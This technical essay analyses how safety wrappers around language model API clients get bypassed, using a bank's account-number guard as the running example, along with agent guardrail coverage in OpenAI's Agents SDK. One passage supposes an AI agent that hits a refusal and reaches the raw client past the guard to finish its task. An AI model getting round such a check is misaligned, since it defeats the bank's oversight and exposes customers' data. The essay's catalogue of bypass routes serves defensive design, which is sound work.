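Security researchers call this kind of power ambient authority. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define it as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone judged worthy. In their example, a Unix program names a file to open but presents no credentials, and the system allows or refuses the request based on who is running the program. `OpenAI()` is similar because the code that calls it doesn't select a key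 or even refer to one.

Requiring the caller to supply the key, as in `Client(api_key)`, is better because code without the key can't create a client. But the key is text, so any code that has it can copy it or pass it to any other code. Miller and colleagues distinguish such copyable keys from object capabilities, where the only permission to use an object is a reference to it, and an object can pass that reference only to objects it is already connected to. Ordinary Python doesn't enforce these restrictions on object references.

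Short-lived credentials do little to stop code from bypassing the wrapper, because all the code in a program shares the identity used to obtain them. OpenAI's library can exchange proof of that identity, issued by a cloud provider, for a temporary token, so the bank need not keep a long-lived key. A thief who copies the token can use it only until it expires. But in OpenAI's example for Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many machines, the proof comes from a file on the machine. Any code in the same program can normally read that file and get its own token.

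A team can at least make this kind of power, called ambient authority, easy to find in code. Docs.rs' *ambient-authority 0.0.2* documents a small package for the programming language Rust. It defines ambient authority as anything a program can do to the outside world without a handle, an object that represents permission to do it. Functions that use ambient authority take an extra argument that serves only as a marker, so a programmer can find every call to them with a text search. This works only for functions whose programmers chose to add the argument.

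### Replacing the check

Code that can read a reference to the wrapped object can bypass the wrapper. If it can also write to the fields where such references are stored, it can change what the wrapper does without removing it. In Python, code that can read a field can usually overwrite it too, so exclusive route and tamper resistance tend to fail together.

Each time `complete` calls `has_account_number`, Python looks up that name in the module where `complete` is defined, so a function left over from testing can replace it. According to Python's tutorial, other code can assign new values to the names in a module and can modify a class after it has been created. `complete` will use the new function the next time it calls `has_account_number`, even though the code of `GuardedModel` is still what its reviewers approved.

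Some well-known tools alter existing objects instead of wrapping them, which programmers call patching. Sentry's *openai.py*, part of an error-monitoring product, replaces the `create` operation in several classes of OpenAI's library with a version that does extra work around the original. LangSmith's *wrap_openai*, a function for tracing model calls, alters the client that the programmer passes to it and returns that same client, despite its name. A change to an object is visible through every reference to it, so a patch also affects calls made through aliases that would bypass a wrapper.

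| What the guard does | Call through an old reference to the same client | Call through a client created later |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a second object, like `GuardedModel` | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Alters the client, like LangSmith | Checked | Unchecked |
| Alters the library's class, like Sentry | Checked | Checked |

LangSmith and Sentry observe calls without blocking them, but a guard could use either technique. Mubit's *LLM Provider Support* shows both techniques in one product that captures data from model calls. In Python, Mubit patches several client libraries in place by default. In JavaScript on Node, it wraps individual clients, which according to its documentation does not cover an unwrapped client created afterwards.

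Altering the class is the best of the three against forgotten references, but it still misses a call that uses a different library or composes the web request directly. Other code can also alter the class and undo the change. Suppose a monitoring tool saves the original `create` operation and installs its own version, and the bank's guard then wraps that version. When the monitoring tool shuts down, it restores the operation it saved, which removes the guard without raising an error, even though both tools worked as designed.

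A stricter language can forbid assignments like these, which would stop most accidents. That ban doesn't protect against code that writes to memory directly, such as a hostile package with a component written in C. All code in a process (a running program with its own memory) shares that memory, and the operating system normally protects it only from other processes.

### An earlier verdict on library wrappers

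Operating-system researchers faced the same problem decades before language model wrappers existed. To open a file, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On most Unix systems, the program calls a small function in a standard library called libc, and that function formats the request and transfers control to the kernel. Some early security tools replaced these functions with versions that ran a check first.

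*User-Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition* (Jain and Sekar, 2000) describes this approach as easy to build and very efficient, but unsuitable for detecting intrusions or confining untrusted programs, because a program can skip the library function and make the system call directly. The library function corresponds to the bank's wrapper, and the direct system call to a web request that other code builds with the bank's key.

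Most researchers had by then moved the check into the kernel, where a program could not avoid it. But a mistake in the checking code there could corrupt other programs or crash the machine, and ordinary users could not install checks of their own. Jain and Sekar instead put the check in a separate process. When the monitored program makes a system call, the kernel pauses it and wakes the monitor, which can examine or change the request before the kernel carries it out. On a 350 MHz computer, this slowed file copying by 5% under light load and 10% under heavy load, and slowed a busy web server by 35%.

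Even with the monitor in a separate process, Jain and Sekar had to guard it against tampering. It typically ran with the same privileges as the program it watched, so the program might try to kill it or lower its priority.

Model calls closely resemble system calls, but any Unix program can make a system call without presenting a credential to the kernel, whereas a model's server requires a key. This difference helps the bank, which can keep the key out of the program by giving it to a separate gateway.

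### How much protection is left

Jain and Sekar were judging defences against programs that an attacker might control. Defenders of wrappers can fairly argue that most code does not fall into that category, and that a wrapper is worth having even if hostile code could bypass it, because it takes only a dozen lines of code and catches nearly all honest mistakes.

For the bank's own programmers, this reply seems right to me neither as a guarantee nor as an excuse, but as an engineering judgement.

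Programmers bypass the guard by mistake when the raw client is easier to reach than the wrapped one. The team can make it harder to reach by creating it inside the call that wraps it, keeping it out of the dependency injection container, and storing the API key under a name the library doesn't look for. A leftover call to `OpenAI()` then fails with a missing-key error instead of sending the prompt unchecked. Most of the remaining bypasses are deliberate. If the guard wrongly refuses an urgent letter, a programmer can still reach the raw client through `_inner`, but the underscore makes this easy to spot in code review.

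Third-party packages are harder to control, because their developers never agreed to the bank's conventions. The unusual key name stops a package that relies on the library's default name. Altering the library's class catches a package that finds the key some other way but uses the same library. If the package needs a client from the bank, the programmer can pass it the wrapper. These measures cover much non-malicious code, but none would stop a hostile package from searching the environment for anything that looks like a key and sending its own request.

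The reply is weakest for code that an AI agent writes and runs inside the process, and it can fail even if the agent isn't hostile. Suppose the bank asks an agent to finish a batch of summaries and one stops with `Refused`. If the agent treats the refusal as a bug, it may read the wrapper's source to find the cause and come across `inner` or, in a product like Vaxelia's, a documented field for reaching the client. Using it may look like an ordinary repair. An underscore might discourage the agent, as it discourages people, but the bank would be relying on the agent's restraint every time it writes code. To rule out the bypass, the bank has to restrict what that code can reach or run it where the key is not available.

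## Self-calls and object identity

The bank can't remove the client's reference to itself, even if it removes every other reference that bypasses the wrapper, whether in a variable, container, callback or returned object. While one of the client's operations is running, `self` refers to the client. If that operation calls another of the client's operations through `self`, the call goes directly to the client and the wrapper's code doesn't run.

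The wrapper and the client are separate objects, so the Python expression `model is client`, which tests whether two names refer to the same object, evaluates to `False`. A program that tracks spending separately for each client object would therefore keep one total for the wrapper and another for the client. In `GuardedModel(Client(api_key))`, Python also finishes creating the client before it creates the wrapper, so the wrapper can't check a test prompt that the client sends as it starts up.

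### The self problem

Lieberman illustrated the difficulty in 1986 with turtles, the objects that draw lines in the teaching language Logo. A turtle has operations `forward` and `back`, and `back 100` works by calling `forward -100` on `self`. To draw dashed lines, a programmer wraps an ordinary turtle. The wrapper intercepts `forward`, splits the distance into short pieces, and moves the ordinary turtle along them with its pen alternately up and down.

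`forward 100` now draws a dashed line. But `back 100` passes through the wrapper to the ordinary turtle, whose `back` calls `forward` on `self`. Under forwarding, `self` is the ordinary turtle, so it draws a solid line.

Lieberman's other example is closer to a guard. A "dribble stream" stands in for a terminal's input and output and also copies every character to a file on disk. It intercepts only the operations that handle a single character, because larger operations such as `print` presumably call them eventually. This works under delegation, but under forwarding `print` runs on the terminal's own stream and calls that stream's single-character operations, so the text appears on the screen but not in the file.

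### Spring's rule about self-calls

Spring, a Java framework, wraps objects in proxies to add behaviour such as retries. Its documentation page *Proxying Mechanisms* gives the example of an object whose method `foo` calls `this.bar()` (`this` is Java's equivalent of `self`). When a caller calls `foo` through the proxy, the added code runs for `foo` but not for `bar`, because the object calls `bar` directly on itself.

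Spring's documentation lists three remedies. The programmer can reorganise the code so that the self-call doesn't happen, which the documentation loosely calls the best approach. The programmer can also give the object a reference to its own proxy and call `bar` through that. As a last resort, the object can get the proxy by calling `AopContext.currentProxy()`. The documentation strongly discourages this because it ties the class to Spring, and it works only if the programmer has configured Spring to expose the proxy.

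All three remedies change the wrapped object's code. That is reasonable for a team that wrote the object, but the bank didn't write its client library. It would have to maintain a modified copy and reapply the change after every update, losing much of the convenience of wrapping.

AspectJ, an aspect-oriented tool for Java, avoids the problem by putting the extra code into the compiled class. There is no separate wrapper object, so self-calls run the extra code too. Patching a class in Python, as Sentry does, has the same effect, because a call to `self.create` inside the library runs the replacement.

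### A batch of five prompts

Suppose the bank's client can also send several prompts in turn:

```
class Client:
    def complete(self, prompt):
        ...    # sends one prompt and returns the reply

    def complete_batch(self, prompts):
        return [self.complete(p) for p in prompts]
```

`GuardedModel` has no `complete_batch`, so calling it on the wrapper raises an error. A programmer who needs it reads the client's source, notices that every prompt in a batch goes through `complete`, and remembers that the wrapper checks `complete`. It seems safe to add a plain forwarding operation to the wrapper:

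```
    def complete_batch(self, prompts):
        return self.inner.complete_batch(prompts)
```

The wrapper and the client each have their own `complete` method, and only the wrapper's includes the check. When the client processes a batch of five prompts, it calls its own `complete` and sends all five unchecked.

The programmer can fix this by having the wrapper's `complete_batch` search every prompt, and later every reply. One outer check is enough here because the client sends only text that came through the wrapper. It is also enough for a retry operation that sends the same prompt up to five times and returns the last reply, but not if the wrapper limits the number of calls, because it would count one call where the supplier may charge for five.

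An outer check is not enough when the client composes its own prompts. For example, a client might have an operation `answer(question)` that lets the model request customer records. The client sends the question, the model requests a record, and the client looks it up and sends it in a second prompt. The model answers after five prompts. The wrapper searches only the question and the final answer, so an account number in the record reaches the model unchecked. If the answer doesn't repeat the number, the bank's logs show no sign of a problem.

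### What the alternatives cost

One alternative is to write the guard as a subclass, a class that inherits another's operations and can replace some of them. Leaving out the check on replies, it looks like this:

```
class GuardedClient(Client):
    def complete(self, prompt):
        if has_account_number(prompt):
            raise Refused("account number in prompt")
        return super().complete(prompt)
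```

`super().complete` is the original version from `Client`. There is now only one object, and its inherited `complete_batch` calls the guarded version of `self.complete`, so the guard checks all five prompts.

The number of checks depends on how the supplier wrote `complete_batch`. If the next version of the library sends all five prompts in a single request without calling `complete`, the number drops from five to zero. The bank has changed nothing and the replies are still correct. Programmers call this the fragile base class problem.

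A subclass also can't guard an object that already exists. Lieberman points out that defining a dribble stream as a subclass would only let a programmer create new streams, not record one already in use. If a framework creates the client and passes it to the bank's code, the bank can't create a `GuardedClient` instead. In Java, a programmer can also mark a class as final, which forbids subclasses, or a method as final, which prevents subclasses from overriding it.

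A proxy can be a subclass of the target's class and still miss the target's self-calls. Spring generates some of its proxies this way, but they pass calls to a separate target object, so the calls that object makes to itself bypass the proxy.

Delegation keeps two objects but passes the wrapper along as `self`. *Forwarding and Delegation*, a textbook chapter, gets this effect by making `self` a parameter of each method. Python methods already have that parameter, so the bank's wrapper can delegate a batch by hand:

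```
    def complete_batch(self, prompts):
        return Client.complete_batch(self, prompts)
```

Python runs the client's batch code with `self` set to the wrapper, so each `self.complete(p)` calls the wrapper's `complete`, which checks the prompt and forwards it to the client. The check runs five times. The technique works on a client that already exists.

The drawback is that the client's code is now running on an object that isn't a client. If `complete_batch` reads `self.timeout`, the program stops with an error because the wrapper has no such field. The programmer can make the wrapper look up missing fields on the client, but that fixes only reads. A line such as `self.calls += 1` would read the old count from the client and store the new one on the wrapper, leaving two different totals.

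A lock can cause a deadlock when self-calls return to the guarded object. Lieberman describes a stream that locks while it handles a message, so that two processes can't write at once. If `print` then sends single characters to the locked stream, those calls wait for `print` to finish while `print` waits for them. In Lieberman's solution, the wrapper passes an unlocked version of itself as `self`. A guard that allows only one model call at a time could deadlock in the same way.

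| Technique | Checks on a batch of five prompts | Can guard an existing client? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding | None, unless the wrapper checks the batch itself | Yes | Self-calls bypass the wrapper |
| Subclassing | Five, if the batch calls `self.complete` | No | An update to the library can remove the checks |
| Delegation | Five, if the batch calls `self.complete` | Yes | The client's code may not find its own fields |

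Büchi and Weck considered programs built from different companies' components, which the end user might combine while the program is running. Programmers cannot write subclasses in advance for combinations they have not foreseen. Büchi and Weck's generic wrappers can wrap an object at run time, and the result counts as a subtype of the object's actual type. For example, a wrapper written for any `Client` could wrap a `StreamingClient`, and code that requires a `StreamingClient` would accept the result.

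A mechanised proof shows that an extension of Java with generic wrappers is type-sound. Roughly, this means that a program that passes the compiler's type checks won't use an object as something it isn't. A wrapper with the right type can still miss every self-call if it forwards calls instead of delegating them, so type soundness doesn't guarantee that a safety check runs. A later project, *Delegation Proxies*, explores proxies that delegate and can be combined in a chain.

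The bank may do better to wrap a lower-level object than to use any of these options. The dribble stream intercepts single characters because all other output eventually becomes single characters. In a model client, the equivalent is the object that sends the web request. If the library lets the bank supply that object, the bank can put the check there, and the client's self-calls will pass through it like all its other calls.

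### Which calls an agent's guardrails check

An agent framework works much like `answer`, in that one request from the program can lead to many model calls. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, has checks called guardrails that programmers attach to agents and tools. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the rules for when they run:

- An input guardrail runs only if its agent is the one that starts the workflow.
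- An output guardrail runs only if its agent writes the final answer.
- A tool guardrail runs only when an agent calls the function tool that carries it. A function tool is an ordinary function that the programmer makes available to an agent.

One agent can pass a conversation to another, which OpenAI calls a handoff. Suppose the bank has a triage agent that directs questions, an accounts agent that looks up records, and a letters agent that writes to customers. Each has input and output guardrails that search for account numbers, and each receives the whole conversation so far. A customer asks for a letter explaining why a payment failed.

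| Model call | What the model receives | What it returns | Guardrail that runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Triage agent | The customer's question | A handoff to the accounts agent | Triage agent's input guardrail |
| 2. Accounts agent | The conversation so far | A request to run the tool `find_record` | None |
| 3. Accounts agent | The conversation and the record | A handoff to the letters agent | None |
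| 4. Letters agent | The conversation and the record | The finished letter | Letters agent's output guardrail |

The programmer attached six guardrails, but only two of them run. If the record contains an account number, the model receives it in the third and fourth calls, and no guardrail checks it first. The output guardrail catches the number only if it appears in the letter.

The SDK is working as documented here. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the guide to the JavaScript version, input guardrails are meant for user input, and programmers attach them to agents because different agents often need different ones. The Python version of *Guardrails* adds that keeping them together makes the code more readable. Unfortunately, it also makes the accounts agent look guarded. Its input guardrail would run if a program started with that agent, but it does nothing when the conversation arrives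 by handoff. (Timing is a separate problem, since by default an input guardrail runs alongside the model instead of before it.)

The opposite mistake is to start with an agent that has no guard. OpenAI's tutorial *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) describes an assistant for a private equity firm, in which a triage agent can hand over to three specialist agents. Only the triage agent has an input guardrail, which checks that a question concerns private equity. In the tutorial's test, the guardrail blocks a question about pizza. If a programmer later wrote a nightly job that started with one of the specialists, that check wouldn't run.

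Tool guardrails suit the bank's problem better because they run no matter which agent calls the tool. An output guardrail on `find_record` could check the record for account numbers before the model receives it and, if it finds one, replace the record with a message. This fits OpenAI's advice for workflows in which one agent manages others: "Put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect." A side effect is a change outside the program, such as a cancelled order. The advice is sound because every agent has to go through the tool to take the action. OpenAI's human approvals follow the same principle, so if a tool requires approval, the run pauses for it even after a handoff.

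Tool guardrails don't cover the handoff itself, OpenAI-hosted tools such as web search, or built-in tools such as the shell tool. OpenAI recommends human approval for shell commands. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes an arrangement in which a main agent stays responsible for the answer and calls specialists as tools. The Python SDK doesn't directly offer tool guardrails for specialists called this way.

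For the bank, each model call is itself a side effect, because it sends text to another company. OpenAI's advice therefore suggests putting a check next to the request, in addition to any on the agents. The tutorial includes a guarded client that could provide this check, but only for agents that use it, as with AxonFlow's wrapped client.

### JavaScript proxies and private fields

JavaScript's built-in `Proxy` creates wrappers. A programmer passes it an object and a set of functions, called traps, that intercept actions such as reading a property. With no traps, the proxy passes everything through to the original object, so a programmer wrapping a client with dozens of operations doesn't have to write a forwarding method for each one.

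These proxies also catch most self-calls. When code calls an operation on the proxy, JavaScript runs the original object's code with `this` set to the proxy, which amounts to delegation. senocular's *Pitfalls of Proxy* shows that calls through `this` reach the traps, but calls through `super` don't. The traps also miss calls that a parent class makes during construction, before the proxy exists.

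As in the Python example, the wrapper may lack fields that the original object's code uses. JavaScript classes can have private fields, whose names begin with `#`. JavaScript enforces this privacy, whereas Python's underscores are only a convention. Only code inside the class can use a private field, and only on an object that has it.

MDN's JavaScript reference page *Proxy* confirms that proxies can't access private fields. In its example, an object stores "123456" in a private field called `#secret`, and reading the object's public property returns "[REDACTED]". Reading the same property through a proxy with no traps raises a `TypeError`, because the object's code looks for `#secret` on `this`, which is now the proxy. MDN describes the proxy as "another object with a different identity".

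Because of this problem, AxonFlow deprecated its TypeScript wrappers as of version 1.4.0 of its package and plans to remove them in version 2.0.0. It says that OpenAI's library from version 4 and Anthropic's from version 0.20 use private fields, and that these are incompatible with `Proxy`-based wrapping. It still supports its Python, Go and Java wrappers.

AxonFlow directs TypeScript users to two other methods. In the first, the program calls the policy check itself before each model call, so a programmer can forget to add the check. AxonFlow's *TypeScript SDK* shows the second, in which the program sends its query to AxonFlow, which checks it and passes it to the model.

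The designers of JavaScript knew about the conflict. In a 2020 discussion on the es-discuss mailing list, one participant quoted Allen Wirfs-Brock, a former editor of the JavaScript standard, as saying that the alternative was private fields "whose privacy was insecure". Wirfs-Brock thought the committee had chosen the lesser evil. This privacy is also useful for a guard. A JavaScript version of `GuardedModel` could keep the client in a field called `#inner`, which a caller couldn't reach by writing `model.inner`.

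That version would also work with the new client libraries. Its `complete` would call `this.#inner.complete(prompt)`, so the client's method would run with the client as `this` and could access its private fields. AxonFlow's problem is therefore specific to transparent proxies.

### Errors and silent bypasses

In MDN's workaround for transparent proxies, the trap runs each method with `this` set to the original object. This avoids the error, but the proxy no longer guards calls that the object makes to its own methods. senocular demonstrates this with a proxy that logs every property it intercepts. When the object calls its own method, the call succeeds but is missing from the log, where it would appear without the workaround.

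For a guard, the error is preferable to the workaround. A programmer notices the error the first time the program uses the affected operation, and the call often stops before the client sends anything. Verou discovered the conflict by tracing errors in an app that combined proxies with objects from a colour library. With the workaround, calls return correct replies but skip the check, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate. A programmer who applies the workaround to a safety wrapper should assume that every self-call goes unchecked.

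The bank can detect such a bypass by running each operation against a stand-in for the model's server that counts the prompts it receives, then comparing that count with the number of prompts the wrapper searched. Tests of the replies won't reveal it. For the forwarded batch, the server receives five prompts and the wrapper searches none. For `answer`, the server receives five and the wrapper searches one. A retry may also produce counts of five and one, which is harmless if the prompt never changed. A mismatch therefore shows which operation to inspect, but not whether anything forbidden got through.

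## Operations that the wrapper does not cover

A programmer can inspect every operation of the bank's client, because it has only `complete` and `complete_batch`. Real client libraries have many more, and coverage is incomplete if the programmer forgets to guard even one that reaches the model. Operations that the wrapper doesn't offer don't affect coverage, because callers can't use them.

### Routes through one client library

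The documentation for OpenAI's Python library describes two standard ways to get text from a model. The main one is `client.responses.create`, and the older one is `client.chat.completions.create`, which OpenAI plans to support indefinitely. A program can add `stream=True` to either call to receive the reply in pieces.

Both operations have variants that send the same prompt to the same model. If a programmer writes `with_raw_response` before `create`, the library returns the server's response with its headers, which help with debugging. If the programmer writes `with_streaming_response` instead, the library reads the response body only when the program requests it.

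The library also has general-purpose operations such as `client.post`, which sends a request to any path on the server. OpenAI provides them for features that the library doesn't yet cover, but `client.post` also accepts the path of a documented feature, such as `/responses`.

Even when the wrapper checks an operation, a caller can also put text in a field that the wrapper doesn't search. In OpenAI's first example of `responses.create`, `input` contains the user's question and `instructions` tells the model how to talk. A wrapper that searches only `input` misses a customer record in `instructions`. If the wrapper searches both, a caller can still send the record through `extra_body`, an option for adding fields that the library doesn't define. The server receives all the fields in one request body and can't tell which option each came from.

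Other routes look less like model calls. To run a batch, the program uploads a file of requests, starts the batch with the file's identifier, and later collects a file of replies. The Realtime interface keeps a connection open for exchanging text and audio with a model. `client.audio.transcriptions.create` sends a recording, which might include a customer reading out an account number. A program can upload training examples with `client.files.create`, so any account numbers in them could reach a model without anyone sending a prompt.

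New versions of a library can add operations that the wrapper does not cover. In the copy of version 1.69.0 of OpenAI's library published by Debian, a Linux distribution, the client has fourteen groups of operations, such as `chat`, `files` and `batches`. Version 2.10.0 adds at least four more: `evals`, `videos`, `realtime` and `containers`. A programmer who had checked every operation in the earlier version would have to check these too.

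### What OpenAI's guarded client covers

The OpenAI Guardrails package supplies a guarded version of this client. It is separate from the Agents SDK, whose guardrails attach to agents and tools. On the package's home page, OpenAI says that guardrails run "automatically on every API call". OpenAI's *Quickstart* is more specific and lists three supported operations: `chat.completions.create`, `responses.create` and `responses.parse`. The last returns the reply in a structure that the program defines.

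| Route | What the program writes | Status in the *Quickstart* |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | `client.responses.create(...)` | Supported |
| Responses with a defined structure | `client.responses.parse(...)` | Supported |
| Chat Completions | `client.chat.completions.create(...)` | Supported |
| Reply in pieces | `stream=True` in a `create` call | Operation supported, option not mentioned |
| Extra fields | `extra_body={...}` in a `create` call | Operation supported, option not mentioned |
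| Asynchronous client | `AsyncOpenAI()` | Supported through `GuardrailsAsyncOpenAI` |
| Models hosted on Microsoft's Azure | `AzureOpenAI()` | Supported through `GuardrailsAzureOpenAI` |
| Raw response | `client.responses.with_raw_response.create(...)` | Not mentioned |
| Response body on request | `client.responses.with_streaming_response.create(...)` | Not mentioned |
| Copy with changed options | `client.with_options(...).responses.create(...)` | Not mentioned |
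| General-purpose request | `client.post("/responses", ...)` | Not mentioned |
| Batch | `client.batches.create(...)` | Not mentioned |
| Realtime connection | `client.realtime.connect(...)` | Not mentioned |

The *Quickstart* doesn't specify whether the guarded client checks the unmentioned operations, refuses them or forwards them unchecked. Refusing them would only be inconvenient. But if the client forwards them unchecked, a program that switches from `create` to `with_raw_response.create` to read a header loses its guard without an error.

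Coverage also differs between languages. OpenAI lists only the two `create` operations for the TypeScript version of the package, so a team that moves a program from Python to TypeScript can't assume that `responses.parse` is still guarded.

A team can check how its version behaves by sending a forbidden prompt through each route to a stand-in server like the one for detecting self-calls. It should repeat the test after every update, because OpenAI still labels the Python package a preview. According to the home page, a guarded reply has a field called `guardrail_results`, which an ordinary reply from OpenAI's library lacks. Code that reads this field after every call would stop with an error if an operation had bypassed the guardrails, but the program would already have sent the prompt.

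Even a supported operation can go unchecked if a guardrail fails to run. By default, the package then reports that the guardrail found nothing wrong and lets the call continue. This happens, for example, when the guardrail's settings name a model that doesn't exist, so a spelling mistake could disable a check on every call. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", although Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults" mean the opposite. Setting `raise_guardrail_errors=True` makes the package fail closed.

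### Forwarding or refusing unknown operations

Anyone who writes a wrapper has to decide what happens when a caller uses an operation that the wrapper doesn't define. `GuardedModel` refuses, because Python raises an error for a missing name. Two more lines make it forward instead:

```
class ForwardingGuard(GuardedModel):
    def __getattr__(self, name):
        return getattr(self.inner, name)
```

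Python runs `__getattr__` only when it can't find a name through normal attribute lookup. `ForwardingGuard` inherits the checked `complete`, so calls to `complete` work as before. For any other name, the guard returns whatever the client has under that name.

Suppose the bank's program also uses `count_tokens`, which measures a prompt on the bank's own machine and sends nothing. With `GuardedModel`, every line that calls `count_tokens` on the wrapper fails until the programmer adds a forwarding operation. Those lines keep working with `ForwardingGuard`, which is much of what people want from a drop-in replacement.

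Then the supplier releases a new version of the client that adds a method, `translate(text)`, which asks the model to translate the text. A programmer at the bank reads the release notes and writes `model.translate(letter)`, where `letter` contains an account number.

With `ForwardingGuard`, Python doesn't find `translate` on the wrapper, so it runs `__getattr__` and gets the client's own method. The client sends the letter unchecked and returns a good translation. The wrapper was correct until the update, and it now fails open even though the bank hasn't changed a line of it.

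With `GuardedModel`, the same line raises an error because the object has no attribute `translate`. The wrapper has failed closed, and the programmer learns about the gap on the first try. A few lines that search the letter, forward it and search the translation fix the problem. But a programmer in a hurry may write `model.inner.translate(letter)` instead, which bypasses the wrapper. A wrapper that refuses too much encourages this, so the bank has to make it quick to add an operation.

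Subclasses forward by default too. `GuardedClient` would inherit `translate`, with no check unless the supplier's code happened to call `self.complete`.

The update might also add an optional argument, so that callers can write `complete(prompt, attachment=record)`. The wrapper's `complete` accepts only a prompt, so Python rejects the call. Many programmers instead write wrappers that accept any additional arguments and pass them on, which saves work after each update. Such a wrapper would search the prompt but send the attachment unchecked.

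Both designs exist in published packages. Guard SDK, a small TypeScript library, has a function that takes an OpenAI client and returns a guarded object. *@guard-sdk/openai API* gives the object's declared type as the original client's type combined with a guarded `chat.completions.create`. A programmer's editor will therefore offer every client operation on the guarded object, without marking which ones are checked.

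Guardrails AI's *guardrails_ai.sdk.chat_completions_api* documents a chat class that imitates the corresponding part of OpenAI's client but inherits from Guardrails AI's own base class rather than one from OpenAI. When OpenAI adds an operation to its library, this class lacks it until Guardrails AI writes its own version.

For a wrapper that only logs calls, forwarding is a reasonable default, since the worst result is a missing line in the log. For a guard, refusing is better, for the same reason that Saltzer and Schroeder preferred lists of permissions. The bank can reduce the inconvenience by keeping a list of operations that a person has reviewed, much like the `legalMessages` set in *Design Patterns*. The wrapper forwards harmless ones such as `count_tokens`, checks those that reach the model, and refuses everything else. A short test then reports anything new after an update:

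```
reviewed = {"complete", "complete_batch", "count_tokens"}
public = {name for name in dir(Client) if not name.startswith("_")}
assert public <= reviewed
```

The second line collects the names of the client's public operations, and the third fails the test if any isn't in the reviewed set. The new `translate` would make the test fail before the bank put the update into use. For OpenAI's library, the test would also have to look inside each group of operations. The test doesn't detect new arguments to existing operations, so someone still has to read the release notes.

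### Checking at the HTTP client

The bank can put one check in the HTTP client that OpenAI's library uses to send its ordinary web requests, instead of checking each operation separately. This client is an object from a package called HTTPX2. A programmer can supply the object and attach a hook to it, which is a function that runs on every request.

OpenAI recommends a fixed check of this kind for a different purpose, which is to protect the certificates that some customers' programs use to identify themselves to the server. A redirect might cause such a program to present its certificate to the wrong server. OpenAI therefore advises customers who need redirects to add a hook that rejects any request to an unexpected address.

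A hook on the HTTP client that searches for account numbers would cover most of the operations in the table. `create`, `parse`, their raw variants and `client.post` all pass through the HTTP client after the library has merged any extra fields into the request. The hook would also search the file uploaded for a batch. If the supplier adds `translate` and it sends an ordinary web request, the hook would cover it without any change.

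The hook also runs on retries. By default, OpenAI's library retries a request up to twice after a timeout or a server error, so one call to `create` can produce three requests. The hook counts all three, which makes it suitable for limiting traffic.

The drawback is that the hook receives bytes instead of separate, labelled messages. The bank's search for eight digits in a row shows why this matters. OpenAI's documentation includes an example that sends a picture as base64, a way of writing binary data with 64 printable characters, ten of which are digits. If the characters are roughly random, the probability that eight in a row are all digits is

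(10/64)⁸ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁷.

A three-megabyte photograph becomes about four million characters when encoded as text, so a search of the whole request would find about 1.4 false account numbers on average. The bank's guard would refuse most such photographs. A wrapper around `create` can avoid this by searching only the parts labelled as text.

The hook can do the same if it parses the request, but then it needs code for each endpoint's format. Chat Completions puts its text under `messages`, while Responses uses `input` and names the parts differently. Even specialists miss such differences. LiteLLM is a gateway that many companies use, and its *v1.90.4* release note says that several guardrails needed a fix before they read Responses text as they read Chat Completions text. The hook also has no information about which part of the program made the call, so it can't easily apply one rule to `chat`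 and another to `report`.

Some calls bypass the hook. The asynchronous client has its own HTTP client, which needs its own hook. `with_options` normally keeps the existing HTTP client, but a caller can use it to substitute another, which may have no hook. A library can also change the package it uses to send requests. FORGE, the tool guard described earlier, wraps the request operations of `httpx`, but OpenAI's library now imports `httpx2`. A guard that replaces functions in `httpx` by name would probably miss these requests until its developers added the new package.

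The Realtime interface bypasses the hook because its connections never pass through the HTTP client. It uses a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time, and OpenAI's library opens it with a separate package called `websockets`. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for openai._client*, a copy of the library's code on a Harvard laboratory's site, has a separate `websocket_base_url` setting for these connections. Certificates that a customer installs on the HTTP client don't apply to these connections either.

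A guard for `realtime` has to check each message, not just the opening of the connection. In OpenAI's example, the program gives only the model's name when it connects and sends its text afterwards as messages. If the bank doesn't need live conversations, its wrapper can leave `realtime` out.

### Garfinkel's five classes of failure

A monitor for system calls also has to cover a large interface. Janus, a research system, confines an untrusted application by checking its system calls. It works much like Jain and Sekar's monitor but uses its own small addition to the Linux kernel. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) sorts the mistakes the Janus project made over several years into five classes: incorrect copies of the operating system's state or code, indirect paths, badly chosen subsets of the interface, side effects of refusals, and race conditions.

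One of the mistakes involved descriptors, the numbers that Unix gives to a program's open files and network connections. The policy in Garfinkel's example concerns a web server. It may accept connections on port 80 using TCP, the protocol that carries web pages. It may create connections using another protocol, UDP, perhaps to look up addresses, but it may not attach a UDP connection to a port. Janus therefore recorded the protocol of each connection when the program created it. A hostile program could defeat this in five steps:

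1. It creates a UDP connection, which gets the number 6. Janus records 6 as UDP.
2. It creates a TCP connection, which gets the number 7. Janus records 7 as TCP.
3. It closes 7.
4. It calls `dup2(6,7)`, which makes 7 another number for the UDP connection. Janus doesn't update its record, so 7 is still listed as TCP.
5. It asks to attach 7 to port 80. Janus finds TCP in its record and allows the call.

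Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and several other people read it, but nobody found the mistake until a rewrite several years later. The project could have added `dup2` and similar calls to the list that Janus tracked, but the programmers chose to have Janus query the kernel whenever it needed the protocol. Janus then gets the right protocol even if nobody remembers every call that can change it.

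A model wrapper can make the same mistake about where its client sends text. Suppose the bank also runs a model on its own server and allows account numbers there. The wrapper records that its client uses the internal address, so it doesn't search the text for account numbers. A caller then uses `with_options` to copy the client with the outside company's address. If the wrapper guards the copy but keeps the old record, it sends account numbers to the outside company unchecked. The wrapper can avoid this by reading the address from each request just before sending it, which is equivalent to querying the kernel.

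Janus also had trouble reimplementing the operating system's logic for working out which file a name like `../foo` meant. Its first version overlooked some of the kernel's rules. The programmers fixed this by calling the kernel's own routine, which also made Janus several hundred lines shorter. A hook that parses requests has a similar problem, because it has to interpret each format exactly as the supplier's server does and can't call the server's code.

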